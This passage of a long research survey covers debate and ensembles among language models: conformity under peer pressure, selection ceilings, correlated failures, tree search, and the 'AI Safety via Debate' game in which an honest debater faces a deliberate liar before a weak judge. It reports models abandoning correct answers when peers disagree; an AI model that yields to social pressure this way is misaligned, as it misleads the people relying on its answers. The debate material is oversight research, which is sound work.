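Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), argue that debates among similar models tend to settle on whatever view most of them held at the start. If that view is a shared misconception, the debate reinforces it.

A calculation using the earlier pump example shows how this can happen. Suppose model A gives March a probability of about 83%, or odds of 5 to 1, and then learns that B and C both say January. If A treats each of them as an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time, each answer multiplies the odds on January by four. The odds on March fall to 5 to 16, and A switches. But if B and C share a flaw that always makes them answer alike, A should count them as one adviser. The odds on March are then 5 to 4, and A should keep its answer. A cannot tell from the two answers alone whether B and C share such a flaw.

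Debate can fail to help even when the models share no particular flaw. Choi, Zhu and Li, the researchers who stripped the names from debates, tested this in *Debate or Vote* (2025), mostly with copies of one model. On seven benchmarks, majority voting alone accounted for most of the gains usually credited to debate. They explain this by treating debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money behaves this way when the bets are on fair coin tosses. In their account, a model's belief in the right answer likewise rises and falls during a debate but does not change on average.

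A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose each of three copies gives the right answer with probability p. All three state an answer, and s is the share of those answers that are right. Each copy then moves a fraction w of the way from its old belief towards what it has just read:

p′ = (1 − w)p + ws

Each stated answer is right with probability p, so the expected value of s is also p. The expected value of p′ is therefore (1 − w)p + wp = p. A single debate can raise or lower belief in the right answer, but on average it leaves that belief unchanged. Choi and colleagues use a richer model, in which each debater keeps a running tally for every possible answer, but the principle is the same.

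Suppose p is 0.6 and w is one half. A vote among the three copies before any exchange is right 64.8% of the time. If the copies read one another's answers once, update and answer again, the vote is right 63.7% of the time. If they continue until their beliefs settle and they all agree permanently, their unanimous answer is right 60% of the time, the same as one copy alone. Three voters do better than one only if they make different mistakes, and by then they all make the same ones.

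Debate is useful only if one of the assumptions behind this result is false. The model assumes that a copy moves towards whatever answer it reads, whether right or wrong. That could be false if correct reasoning is more convincing than faulty reasoning. The model also assumes that no debater brings in new information, such as a document that only it has or the result of running code.

Debate may not raise accuracy even if models are slightly more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. If 80% of the answers are right before the debate, there are four right answers for every wrong one, so accuracy rises only if models correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they abandon right ones. If 60% are right, the threshold is one and a half times. Debate is therefore harder to justify on questions the models already answer well, unless they rarely abandon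 a right answer.

### Good revisions and bad ones

Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* why it is difficult to let models revise their answers freely while blocking the revisions that make things worse. A revision is harmful if the model gives up a right answer, and potentially beneficial if it gives up a wrong one. Recognising a harmful revision therefore requires determining that the original answer was right, and a system that could do that reliably would have little need for a debate.

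Hu measured how close models come to this knowledge. In the main experiments, small open models from four developers answered multiple-choice questions and then, without any debate, saw a summary of how a panel of peers had answered. Hu constructed the summaries to contradict the model, so as to isolate the effect of social pressure. In one case, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the reverse answer after seeing that three peers had all picked it.

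A filter would need a signal that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Hu tried the models' stated confidence, the probabilities they assigned to their answers, and their internal activity. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the best signal ranked the pair correctly between 64% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger Qwen models did better than the smallest, but the improvement levelled off well short of 100%. A confidence-based filter that caught about 95% of the harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. The reasons that models wrote for changing their answers did not help to tell the two kinds of revision apart. Hu also altered the models' internal activity to make them rely more or less on their own answers. This changed how often they revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and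 fell together.

The same weakness has larger effects in a group. Hu's groups nearly always agreed on the right answer when most members started with it, but tended to converge on the shared mistake when most started wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the final consensus was right 71% to 100% of the time when most members started right, and 0% to 32% of the time when most started wrong. The tipping point came when a little over a third of the members were right. Increasing the group from 6 members to 24 did not help, and neither did hiding how confident the members were. Hu calculated that a filter would have to rank pairs correctly at least 96% of the time to prevent groups from converging on a mistake.

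The models in these experiments saw counts and sometimes confidence, but never an argument, so the results show only the effect of peer pressure. Hu's logical point applies to real debates too, because telling good revisions from bad ones always amounts to judging the original answer. But a good argument may improve that judgement by giving the model something to check. The measured ceiling of 89% therefore might not hold when models see one another's working.

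### Debates between different models

Most of the negative results come from debates between copies of one model, perhaps because copies add little to each other's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple way of adding variety, called Heter-MAD, which picks a model at random from a mixed pool each time a debater has to respond and leaves the rest of the debate design unchanged. All five designs they tested improved over their single-model versions. This is the most encouraging result for debate among different models, but it does not show that the arguing helped, because a vote among the same mixed models would also benefit from the variety. Settling the question would require comparing the debates with that vote.

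Hu's mixed groups did less well, scoring 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA while their best member scored 71% to 77%. When a minority had the right answer at the start, the majority usually outvoted it. Here too, the models saw only their peers' votes.

Different models do at least disagree more openly. Qian's committees, which were copies of one model, sibling models or models from different developers, debated 50 questions about politics and society. Qian measured disagreement in five layers: how far a member reports agreeing with the argument it is answering, whether its text expresses that same level of agreement, whether its chosen option changes after a turn, how far its probabilities move, and how its final position compares with its position before the debate.

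The prompt's tone had a large effect on the first layer. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the committee, when instructed to look for common ground, but in 10% to 19% when instructed to test the other position hard. Under the second instruction, debaters from different developers in two-member debates leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for copies of one model. An outside model that rated the replies without seeing the members' own ratings mostly matched them, though it rated some of the milder agreement as stronger than the member had reported.

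Members rarely changed their positions. In two-member debates, a member switched its option after about 4% or 5% of turns, with similar rates for copies, siblings and models from different developers. Over a whole debate, the final option matched the first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. After an opponent's objection, the Qwen model in the mixed committee usually went from completely to mostly agreeing with its own earlier statement, but kept the same option.

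Hu's models gave way to their peers, while Qian's barely moved. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Hu's models were mostly small and were shown a count of opposing votes on questions with a right answer. Qian's were newer and read arguments on matters of opinion, without seeing which option the opponent now favoured. Qian's experiment shows that a lively exchange of objections can leave the final count almost unchanged, but it cannot show whether the models should have changed their minds, because opinion questions have no right answer.

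A larger test of models from different developers used peer review, a task where people already rely on independent opinions. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models went through the stages of a real review: separate reports, a reply from the paper's authors, a discussion among reviewers, and a decision by an area chair, who weighs the reviews. The researchers compared the models with the human record at each stage.

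Individually, the models gave scores that agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as the humans agreed with one another. But the panel of eight models was worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Even pooled, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

AI reviewers' ratings moved closer together after the models read one another's reviews, but no closer to human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The researchers tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

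The study also tested the final decision separately, with nine models in the role of area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read reviews by other models, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews, Newsroom America reports. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but most recommended rejecting it when they read the human reviews.

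Some of that difference comes from how the comparison was set up. The conference chairs had read the same human reviews when they decided, so anyone who reads those reviews is more likely to reach the same decision. Human decisions are also an imperfect standard, and the main count of missed weaknesses leaves out faults that only the models found. But the convergence of the ratings is harder to attribute to the comparison. If the discussion had brought out sound criticisms that some reviewers had overlooked, the ratings should have moved at least a little towards those of the human reviewers.

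### Where an exchange helps

The evidence for debate is strongest in mathematics. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues with GPT-4o mini, two of the five designs beat self-consistency on competition problems, by 1.4 and 2.0 points, although self-consistency stayed ahead on the easier school problems. Du and colleagues found their clearest gain over a vote in arithmetic, and the cases in which every copy started wrong and ended right also come from arithmetic. A reader can redo a calculation and find the faulty step, which gives correct working an advantage over incorrect working that the martingale model leaves out. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has no working to check and can only compare its answer with the dates its peers give.

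Programming offers a similar opportunity, because a program either works or does not, but the results vary. AgentVerse, a design that chooses roles to suit the task and has a judge model decide the outcome, beat chain-of-thought on the HumanEval programming benchmark, 85.6% to 78.1%, but lost to it on MBPP, another programming benchmark, 58.9% to 62.3%. Across all four models, the debate designs did worse on programming than on mathematics.

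Debate can also help with longer texts, where a simple vote is not possible. Du and colleagues had copies of one model write short biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists. The copies often disagreed on facts they were uncertain about, and they tended to drop those facts during debate. The final biographies were more accurate partly because they contained fewer guesses. However, a false claim that all the copies make is likely to survive.

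One comparison in Ji's experiments isolates the effect of the exchange fairly well. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia with detailed evidence, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when the copies could read everything from the previous round, and 78.8% when they could not. The model, roles and evidence were the same in both conditions, so reading earlier arguments probably caused the improvement. However, the better result was less than a percentage point above the 82.8% that GPT-5 mini achieved alone.

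Debate can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones, so it may be better to use it only on selected questions. Ji trained a small program to predict from the first verdicts when a debate would do harm. On WiCE, debating every item scored about two points below the single model, while debating only the most promising 5% scored 0.6 points above it. Hu recommends giving the models retrieved evidence or an outside checker's verdict before they revise their answers. In Hu's tests, models that read a unanimously wrong panel made harmful revisions about 2.2 times as often as models that read a panel whose members disagreed.

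## When does combining models beat the best single one?

Combining models beats the best single one when the others avoid some of its mistakes and the procedure can select the right answer. The first condition holds on most tests, but the second often fails. On nearly all the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, yet their vote did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Zhang and colleagues found that debates among models drawn from a mixed pool (Heter-MAD) did better than debates among copies of one model, but someone deciding what to run also needs to know how a mixture compares with its best member.

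### The selection ceiling

Many procedures return an answer that one of the models gave. Majority voting does this, and so do routers and cascades. A router sends each question to the model predicted to do best. A cascade runs a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only when the first model's answer seems uncertain.

All of them face the same limit. Let β be the co-failure rate, the share of questions on which every model in the pool is wrong. On those questions the procedure has only wrong answers to return, so it is wrong whichever one it picks. At best it is right on all the others, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. A perfect selector, which finds a right answer whenever the pool contains one, would reach that limit exactly. If the best single model has accuracy a, the largest possible gain over it is

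(1 − β) − a

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this argument to language models, although the ceiling comes from older research on combining classifiers. For Colombian law, β was 1.6%, so a perfect selector would have scored 7.9 points higher than Gemini, but the vote scored 6.2 points lower than Gemini.

The ceiling holds only if the final answer is one that the models had already given when β was measured. Chen counts debate among the procedures that it limits, but a debate can end on a new answer. In Du and colleagues' arithmetic example, three copies of a model all started with wrong answers and ended with the right one. Averaging can also produce a right answer that no model gave. If the true figure is 100, estimates of 90 and 110 are both wrong, but their average is right.

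### Why correlation does not give the ceiling

Developers often use the error correlation ρ to decide whether models are worth combining. With three or more models, ρ does not determine β, even if every pair's correlation is known exactly. The table shows two pools of three models, each answering ten two-option questions.

| Question | Models wrong in the first pool | Models wrong in the second pool |
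|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | none | C |
| 5 to 10 | none | none |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two questions out of ten, and any two models are both wrong on one. The correlation between any two models' errors is therefore the same in both pools: (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375. But β is zero in the first pool and 10% in the second.

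Voting can score below a single model even when β is low. In the first pool, at least one model is always right, but two wrong models outvote it on three questions, so the vote scores 70%, while each model alone scores 80%. In the second pool, the vote reaches the ceiling of 90%.

The gap between what ρ suggests and what β is can widen as a pool grows. Suppose 5% of questions contain a trap that catches every model, and on the rest each model errs independently 10% of the time. With m models,

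β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ᵐ

which is 5.1% for three models and never falls below 5%, however many more join. A standard statistical model fitted only to the error rates and pairwise correlations would predict a β that keeps shrinking towards zero. Anyone relying on it would expect a large pool to cover almost every question, and would miss the trap.

### The blind spot that was a grading error

Chen looked for such traps in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. In the first analysis, from June 2026, all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The resulting β of 5.2% was about two and a half times what the pairwise correlations predicted, and the failures looked like a weakness shared by the whole industry.

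An audit then traced all 17 failures to faults in the evaluation. Sixteen were grading defects, such as a reference answer in a form that no response could match, and the last was an answer cut off before its end. The project's page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), updated in September, gives the corrected count as 0 of 330 and the best single model's accuracy as 98.8%, up from 83.6% in the June paper. The 17 problems could account for only about five points of that rise, so the corrections must have affected many other answers too.

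The best model scores 98.8% and the observed β is zero, so a perfect selector could add 1.2 points. Chen's more cautious bound is 4.8 points, which allows for sampling error and for having picked the best of 67 models on the same questions. The true β could also be as high as about 1%, even with zero failures in 330 questions.

The other tests changed in the same direction. After the audit, there was no question that all the models failed on a harder set of mathematics problems, on the AIME competition, on the graduate science test GPQA, or in competitive programming. On MMLU-Pro, all the models failed one of 124 questions, and the people who reviewed it judged it ambiguous. Chen had also removed the answer options from 79 GPQA questions and reported that all the models then failed ten of them. Most of those ten made no sense without their options. Of the 79 questions, 54 still made sense,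 and at least one model answered each of these correctly. If all five of the model judges have to agree that an answer is right, there are four that every model failed.

This withdraws the main evidence for large shared blind spots in the 2026 pool, along with Chen's earlier conclusion that open-ended questions expose them. It also shows how easily a faulty answer key can be mistaken for a shared blind spot. In both cases every model fails the question, and no statistic computed from the failures can distinguish the two, so someone has to read the questions.

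### Knowing which model to trust

A ceiling near 100% is weak evidence that combining models will work well, because a question counts as covered even if only one weak model in a pool of 67 gets it right. Ten models each guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 94% of the time, but nobody could tell which answer it was. Shared blind spots appear to be rare on these tests, so the obstacle is knowing which model to trust on each question.

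Chen's attempts to predict from the question alone which model would be right did badly. The June paper tested four routers on 15 models from nine providers. It used a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, on which a perfect selector would have scored 4.4 points above the best model. A simple router trained on the words in each question scored 90.6% on new questions, against 90.1% for the best model, a difference well within the noise. Two more powerful trained routers did worse than always using the best model. For the fourth, Chen gave GPT-5-mini a summary of every model's strengths and asked it to choose, and it sent every question to the best model. The mix included problems from MATH-500, so the audit may change these figures. Even so, Chen's explanation that a question's wording gives little hint of which strong model will be right when they disagree is plausible.

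A cascade has more information to use because it runs the first model before deciding whether to call another. In Chen's version, GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and if the answers disagreed too much, the question went to Claude Opus 4.8. On new questions, this was 11.4 points more accurate than randomly assigning questions to the two models at the same cost. Nearly all of the advantage disappeared when Chen added noise to the confidence signal until it was barely better than chance. However, random assignment is a much easier baseline to beat than Opus.

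When models differ in accuracy, a vote among them tends to be less accurate than the best one alone. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from the 15 models and compared each trio's vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 2 points lower on the easier mix and 10 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

### Mixing models or repeating one

Researchers have disagreed about whether mixing different models helps when the models are good. In 2024 Wang and colleagues proposed Mixture-of-Agents, in which a layer of "proposer" models answers the question, models in the next layer read all those answers and write their own, and a final "aggregator" model combines what it has read into one response. They reported that proposers from different families gave better results than any single model. In 2025 Li and colleagues replaced the varied proposers with repeated outputs from one strong model, a design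 they called Self-MoA, and reported that it beat the mixture on every benchmark they tried. They argued that weaker proposers add variety but lower the average quality of what the aggregator reads.

If that is right, mixing models should help when they are equally good. Chen tested this with six models of fairly similar accuracy, from 74% to 86.5%, comparing answers from three different models with three answers from the best one. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model. The mixed combination was more accurate in all 60 random divisions of the data, by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain in the June analysis was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

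Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, propose that both sides of the dispute may be right, and that the outcome depends on how well the last step picks among the candidates. Let M be the average quality of a team's answers and O the average quality of the best answer in each set. A selector has quality s, where 0 means that it does no better than a random pick and 1 means that it always finds the best answer. The expected quality of what it returns is

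Q = sO + (1 − s)M

Copies of one model, on their assumption, produce answers so alike that there is nothing to select, so a team of copies stays at that model's own level, a, whatever the selector. Suppose the mixed team has a lower average than a but a higher best answer. As s rises from 0 to 1, Q climbs in a straight line from M to O and crosses a exactly once, at

s* = (a − M) / (O − M)

Below this threshold the copies win, and above it the mixed team does.

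The threshold can be high, as the Colombian law figures show. The average model scored about 0.75, the best scored 0.905, and a perfect selector would have scored 0.984, so s* is about 0.66. The vote scored 0.843, which gives an s of about 0.40. If all the members had been as good as the best one, M would have equalled a and the threshold would have been zero, so any selector better than a random pick would have beaten the best model. This fits Chen's result for models of similar accuracy.

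The formula is limited as a design guide because s depends on the team as well as the selection rule. In each of the two ten-question pools above, a random pick is right 80% of the time. A majority vote has an s of −0.5 in the first pool and 1 in the second, although the members' accuracy and the correlations are the same in both. A designer therefore cannot measure s for a selector on one team and assume it holds for another. Maryanskyy and colleagues present the formula as a way of organising results, and their reconciliation of the earlier papers as a hypothesis.

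The experiment used 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging code to writing poems and policy advice. One team had three copies of Claude Opus, another combined Opus with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third combined Opus with Gemini and the weaker Claude Haiku. To produce the final answer, either a panel of three other models picked the best candidate, the team's members voted, or Claude Sonnet blended the candidates in a single round. The win rates below are against one ordinary answer from Opus, so 0.5 means no improvement. The panel that picked the winners also gave the scores in the first column, and judges with no part in the selection gave those in the second.

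| Team | Final step | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini, Haiku | Panel picks | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Panel picks | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Panel picks | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Sonnet blends | 0.179 | 0.312 |

When the judges change, the results stay in mostly the same order, but the mixed teams lose more than half of their advantage. The original panel was judging its own choices, which probably inflated the first column. The second column relies on only two judges, because a third called almost every comparison a tie. Both columns show which texts the judges preferred on tasks that mostly have no answer key, so they provide little evidence about which answers are true.

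Two of the more striking findings have other possible explanations. Blending did badly, but the blending model was Sonnet, which is less capable than Opus, so its own writing may have lowered the quality. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that the team with a weak member scored higher because a weak member makes the best candidate easier to spot, though they label this result exploratory. Haiku replaced GPT-5.4 in that team, so removing GPT-5.4 could also explain the higher score. The better-supported conclusion is that, with the same three strong models, having a panel pick one answer worked better than having the members vote or one model blend the answers.

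### Choosing the members

A designer can also try choosing models whose mistakes will differ. *SLM-MUX* (2025) describes a search for good combinations of small models. The search needs questions with known answers, and it favours sets in which at least one member is right on as many of them as possible, which is the same as making β small. It also subtracts a penalty for overconfident contradictions. The penalty makes sense because a confidently wrong member can mislead whatever rule chooses between the answers. On competition mathematics, the resulting system beat self-consistency, Mixture-of-Agents and the debate design of Du and colleagues.

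Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, avoid that requirement by comparing how models write. They collected responses from 38 models, offered by 20 providers, to 100 open-ended prompts, and used a file compressor to measure how much structure two responses have in common. A compressor saves space by exploiting patterns, so texts with shared patterns take less room together than apart. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x and C(xy) that of the two texts joined, the distance is

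[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two texts that each compress to 1,000 bytes, and together to 1,600, have a distance of 0.6. Length and the mix of characters also affect this number, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters of every response, measured the distances again, and removed the part that the shuffled texts could predict. The remainder reflects order and structure within the responses. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, although it describes the outputs and does not directly measure the computation inside a model.

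Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The effect was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22, and it weakened to −0.11 with a stronger model measuring meaning. With this measure held fixed, pairs whose responses differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers, and in the main analysis they shared somewhat more.

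As a practical test of their diversity measure, Tieman and Markou used it to choose panels of five models. They took the 200 most diverse of 501,942 possible panels and compared them with panels of equally accurate models. An answer needed three of the five votes.

| Per 100 questions | Most diverse sets | Equally accurate sets |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

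Diverse panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers. Roughly two thirds of those questions were answered correctly instead, and the rest had no majority answer. When four of five votes were required, the diverse panels mainly abstained more often and were no more reliable when they did answer. A designer can use this method to choose a better panel without an answer key, but the comparison was only between panels, so it does not show whether the chosen panel would beat its best member.

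### Searching with several models

The methods so far pick among finished answers, but a search can also improve them. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes one such search, adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS). The root of the tree is the problem, and every other point, or node, is a complete attempted answer with a score between 0 and 1. (In a judged debate, by contrast, the two opponents explore a tree of claims.) An answer developed from an earlier one is that answer's child.

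Each round adds one answer. The program starts at the root and either requests a completely new answer or follows an existing branch. At each node it reaches, it either requests another revision of that answer or follows an existing revision. A model writing at the root receives only the problem, while one writing further down also receives earlier attempts and feedback on them, such as error messages. A scoring program then marks the new answer, and the score updates the estimates for every branch above it.

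The program chooses between new and old answers by Thompson sampling. For each option, it keeps a probability distribution for the score that the next answer would get. It draws one random number from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw. If one branch has scored 0.2 and another has scored 0.7 and 0.8, the second usually gets the highest draw. But an option with a wide, uncertain distribution sometimes wins, so the search keeps trying alternatives.

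Writing a new answer is always uncertain, because nobody has seen its score. One version of the method estimates it from the branches that already exist. The score of an answer in branch j is

r = αⱼ + noise, with αⱼ = μ + a random deviation

where αⱼ is the branch's own level and μ the general level for this problem. For a new branch, the program has no scores from which to estimate α, so it relies on μ and on how widely the existing branches vary. If all the attempts so far are poor and much alike, the program expects little from another one. If they vary a great deal, a new attempt has a better chance of standing out.

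When several models are available, the program also chooses which one writes the next answer, using the same calculation it uses to choose branches. Each model gets a distribution based on the scores of all the answers it has written for this problem. The program draws a value from each distribution and calls the model with the highest one. Early calls are spread fairly evenly, and later ones go mostly to the models whose answers are scoring well. Another version keeps separate estimates for every model at every node, which is useful when one model is good at first attempts and another at repairs.

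Even with a single model, the search does not always beat repeated separate attempts. Misaki and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 up to 128 calls per problem. On CodeContest, a programming benchmark, versions of the search using GPT-4o solved 40.2% to 40.6% of problems, compared with 37.9% for taking the best-scoring of many separate attempts. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, separate attempts did best with both models, but the search did better than separate attempts when DeepSeek-V3 was given 512 calls.

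In Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*, the test with several models used the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The models wrote the rule as a computer program, and the score was the share of the example pairs that the program reproduced. The test had 120 puzzles and allowed up to 250 model calls for each.

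| Method | Puzzles with at least one correct program |
|---|---|
| o4-mini, separate attempts | 23% |
| o4-mini, tree search | 27.5% |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, tree search | over 30% |

The three models come from different developers. DeepSeek-R1 did not do particularly well alone but still increased the number of solvable puzzles. On 120 puzzles, though, the rise from 27.5% to just over 30% is only a few more puzzles. The 23% for separate attempts was far above o4-mini's score on a single try, which also bears on Maryanskyy and colleagues' assumption about copies. Answers from one model can vary a great deal, and that variation is useful if there is a way to tell the good answers from the bad.

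### Why search escapes the ceiling, and what it needs

On one puzzle that none of the three models could solve alone, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini used it as a hint to reach a correct one. A vote or a router would have failed, because it can only choose among the models' own answers, and all of those were wrong. The ceiling set by β is measured on those same answers, so it does not limit a search that can produce new ones.

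A search that combines models can find a correct answer and still fail to select it for submission. The ARC-AGI-2 contest allows two final answers per puzzle. When Sakana AI chose them with a simple rule that favoured high-scoring programs written late in the search, its three-model system solved 19.2% of the puzzles. The search had found a correct program for over 30%, so the final selection missed more than a third of the puzzles it could have solved. Sakana AI doesn't report a two-answer score for the search with o4-mini alone, so the advantage of combining models under contest rules is unknown.

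The losses are possible because the scores measure something slightly different from correctness. A program can reproduce all the example pairs and still apply the wrong rule to the new grid. Likewise, a solution to a programming contest problem may pass the public tests and fail the hidden ones. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) notes that AB-MCTS takes an external scoring function as given rather than building or training its own evaluator. Misaki and colleagues list the need for a reliable scoring function as a limitation of their method.

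For many questions, such as a stranger's birthday, no such function exists. A model could score the candidates instead, but then its errors would steer the search. If it gave high scores to a certain kind of wrong answer, the program would use more calls to refine answers of that kind, and allowing more calls overall would give it more chances to find one that the judge would score highly. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, which suggests that this could happen even with a judge from another developer.

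In June 2026 Sakana AI released Sakana Fugu, a language model trained to call other models, including copies of itself. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), it decides which models to involve, what instructions to give them, how to combine or verify their work, and when to write the final answer. It builds on two systems called Trinity and Conductor, and the announcement does not mention AB-MCTS. AB-MCTS starts each problem with no information about which model suits it, whereas Fugu uses what it learned in training. Fugu also has more information than Chen's routers, which received only the question, because it can look at one model's work before calling the next.

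Sakana AI reports that the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, performs as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, two models it cannot call. The company also reports that Fugu Ultra does better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in applications such as automated research and mechanical design. If so, a trained coordinator can outperform strong single models on long tasks, where it can check intermediate work. But the benchmark scores for Fable 5 and Mythos Preview come from their developer, so they do not show what either model would achieve with as many calls as Fugu Ultra makes.

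## When does a contest between two debaters reward honesty?

A contest between two debaters rewards honesty when the opponent can do the work needed to expose a false claim. Whether the opponent can do so depends on the rules of the debate and the structure of the argument. Since 2018, researchers have proved theorems about several sets of rules. Judged debate is meant to provide a reliable score for choosing among candidate answers, which is often missing. A judge who cannot grade a whole answer may still be able to settle one small dispute about it, but this helps only if competition leads the debaters to a dispute that matters.

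### The original game

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information in a limited number of short statements. Unlike in Khan and colleagues' version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to argue for something false.

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater can win by refuting an opponent's false statement, and at equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues did not prove the claim for human judges. They left it to be tested by experiment, and supported it with an argument about how much a short debate can establish.

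In the earlier example of the replacement pump, model A claims that the pump's cover runs until 10 March 2027, and model B disputes this. Suppose each model makes one statement and the judge then checks one fact. If A has two possible arguments and B has two possible replies to each, there are four possible debates.

| A's argument | B's reply | What the judge finds |
|---|---|---|
| The contract grants the longer of two periods | The original guarantee lapsed on replacement | The contract has no such term, so A wins |
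| The contract grants the longer of two periods | The original guarantee had under twelve months left | It had fourteen, so A wins |
| A salesman promised cover until March | The salesman had no authority to promise it | He had none, so B wins |
| A salesman promised cover until March | The promise concerned another pump | It concerned this one, so A wins |

A's claim stands because one of its arguments survives every reply. If A plays well, it cites the contract, B tries one of the two replies, and the judge checks a single fact. The other three debates never take place, but the result is still evidence about them, because B would have used a better reply if it had one. A debate with twenty statements and two options at each turn could go about a million ways, and the judge would still read only one of them.

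One path can stand in for the whole tree only if both debaters play well. If A opens with the salesman, B can win, and the judge will reject a true claim. Each debater also has to keep to one line of argument. If A could switch to the contract after losing on the salesman, the judge would have to follow several paths and the debate would no longer be short.

### Longer debates and harder questions

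Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need, gives a way to measure what a debate could settle. If q is the question and H is a judge that runs quickly and outputs 1 for "true", the pump debate is the problem of deciding whether ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that there is some argument x that wins against every reply y. Each further statement in a debate adds another quantifier, alternating between ∃ ("there is some") and ∀ ("for every").

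| Statements | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse memory, it can work through an enormous number of cases one at a time. Finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves is in PSPACE.

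Irving and colleagues observe that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. For example, suppose debater A claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. A must then say how many are in each half of the range, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The second figure is wrong, so the other debater, B, challenges it. A now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and B challenges the second figure again. A then claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. B challenges the last claim, A has to name 14 or 15 as prime, and the judge checks that single number. A range of 16 numbers takes four halvings to settle, and a range of 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100.

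The judge's part is easy, but B's isn't, because B has to know how many primes each half contains to know which one to challenge. The theorem makes this possible by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

### A test with six pixels

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six bright pixels chosen at random, and it was correct 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player named the true digit and a liar named another. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six, and the player whose digit the judge rated as more likely won. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win meant beating the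 liar on all nine false digits. With four pixels, accuracy was 48.2% when the pixels were random and 85.2% with debate.

The liar had to commit to a false digit at the start. When Irving and colleagues instead let the liar change its answer during play and win with any wrong verdict, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This fits the theory, in which a debate can be short only because each side commits to a line of argument.

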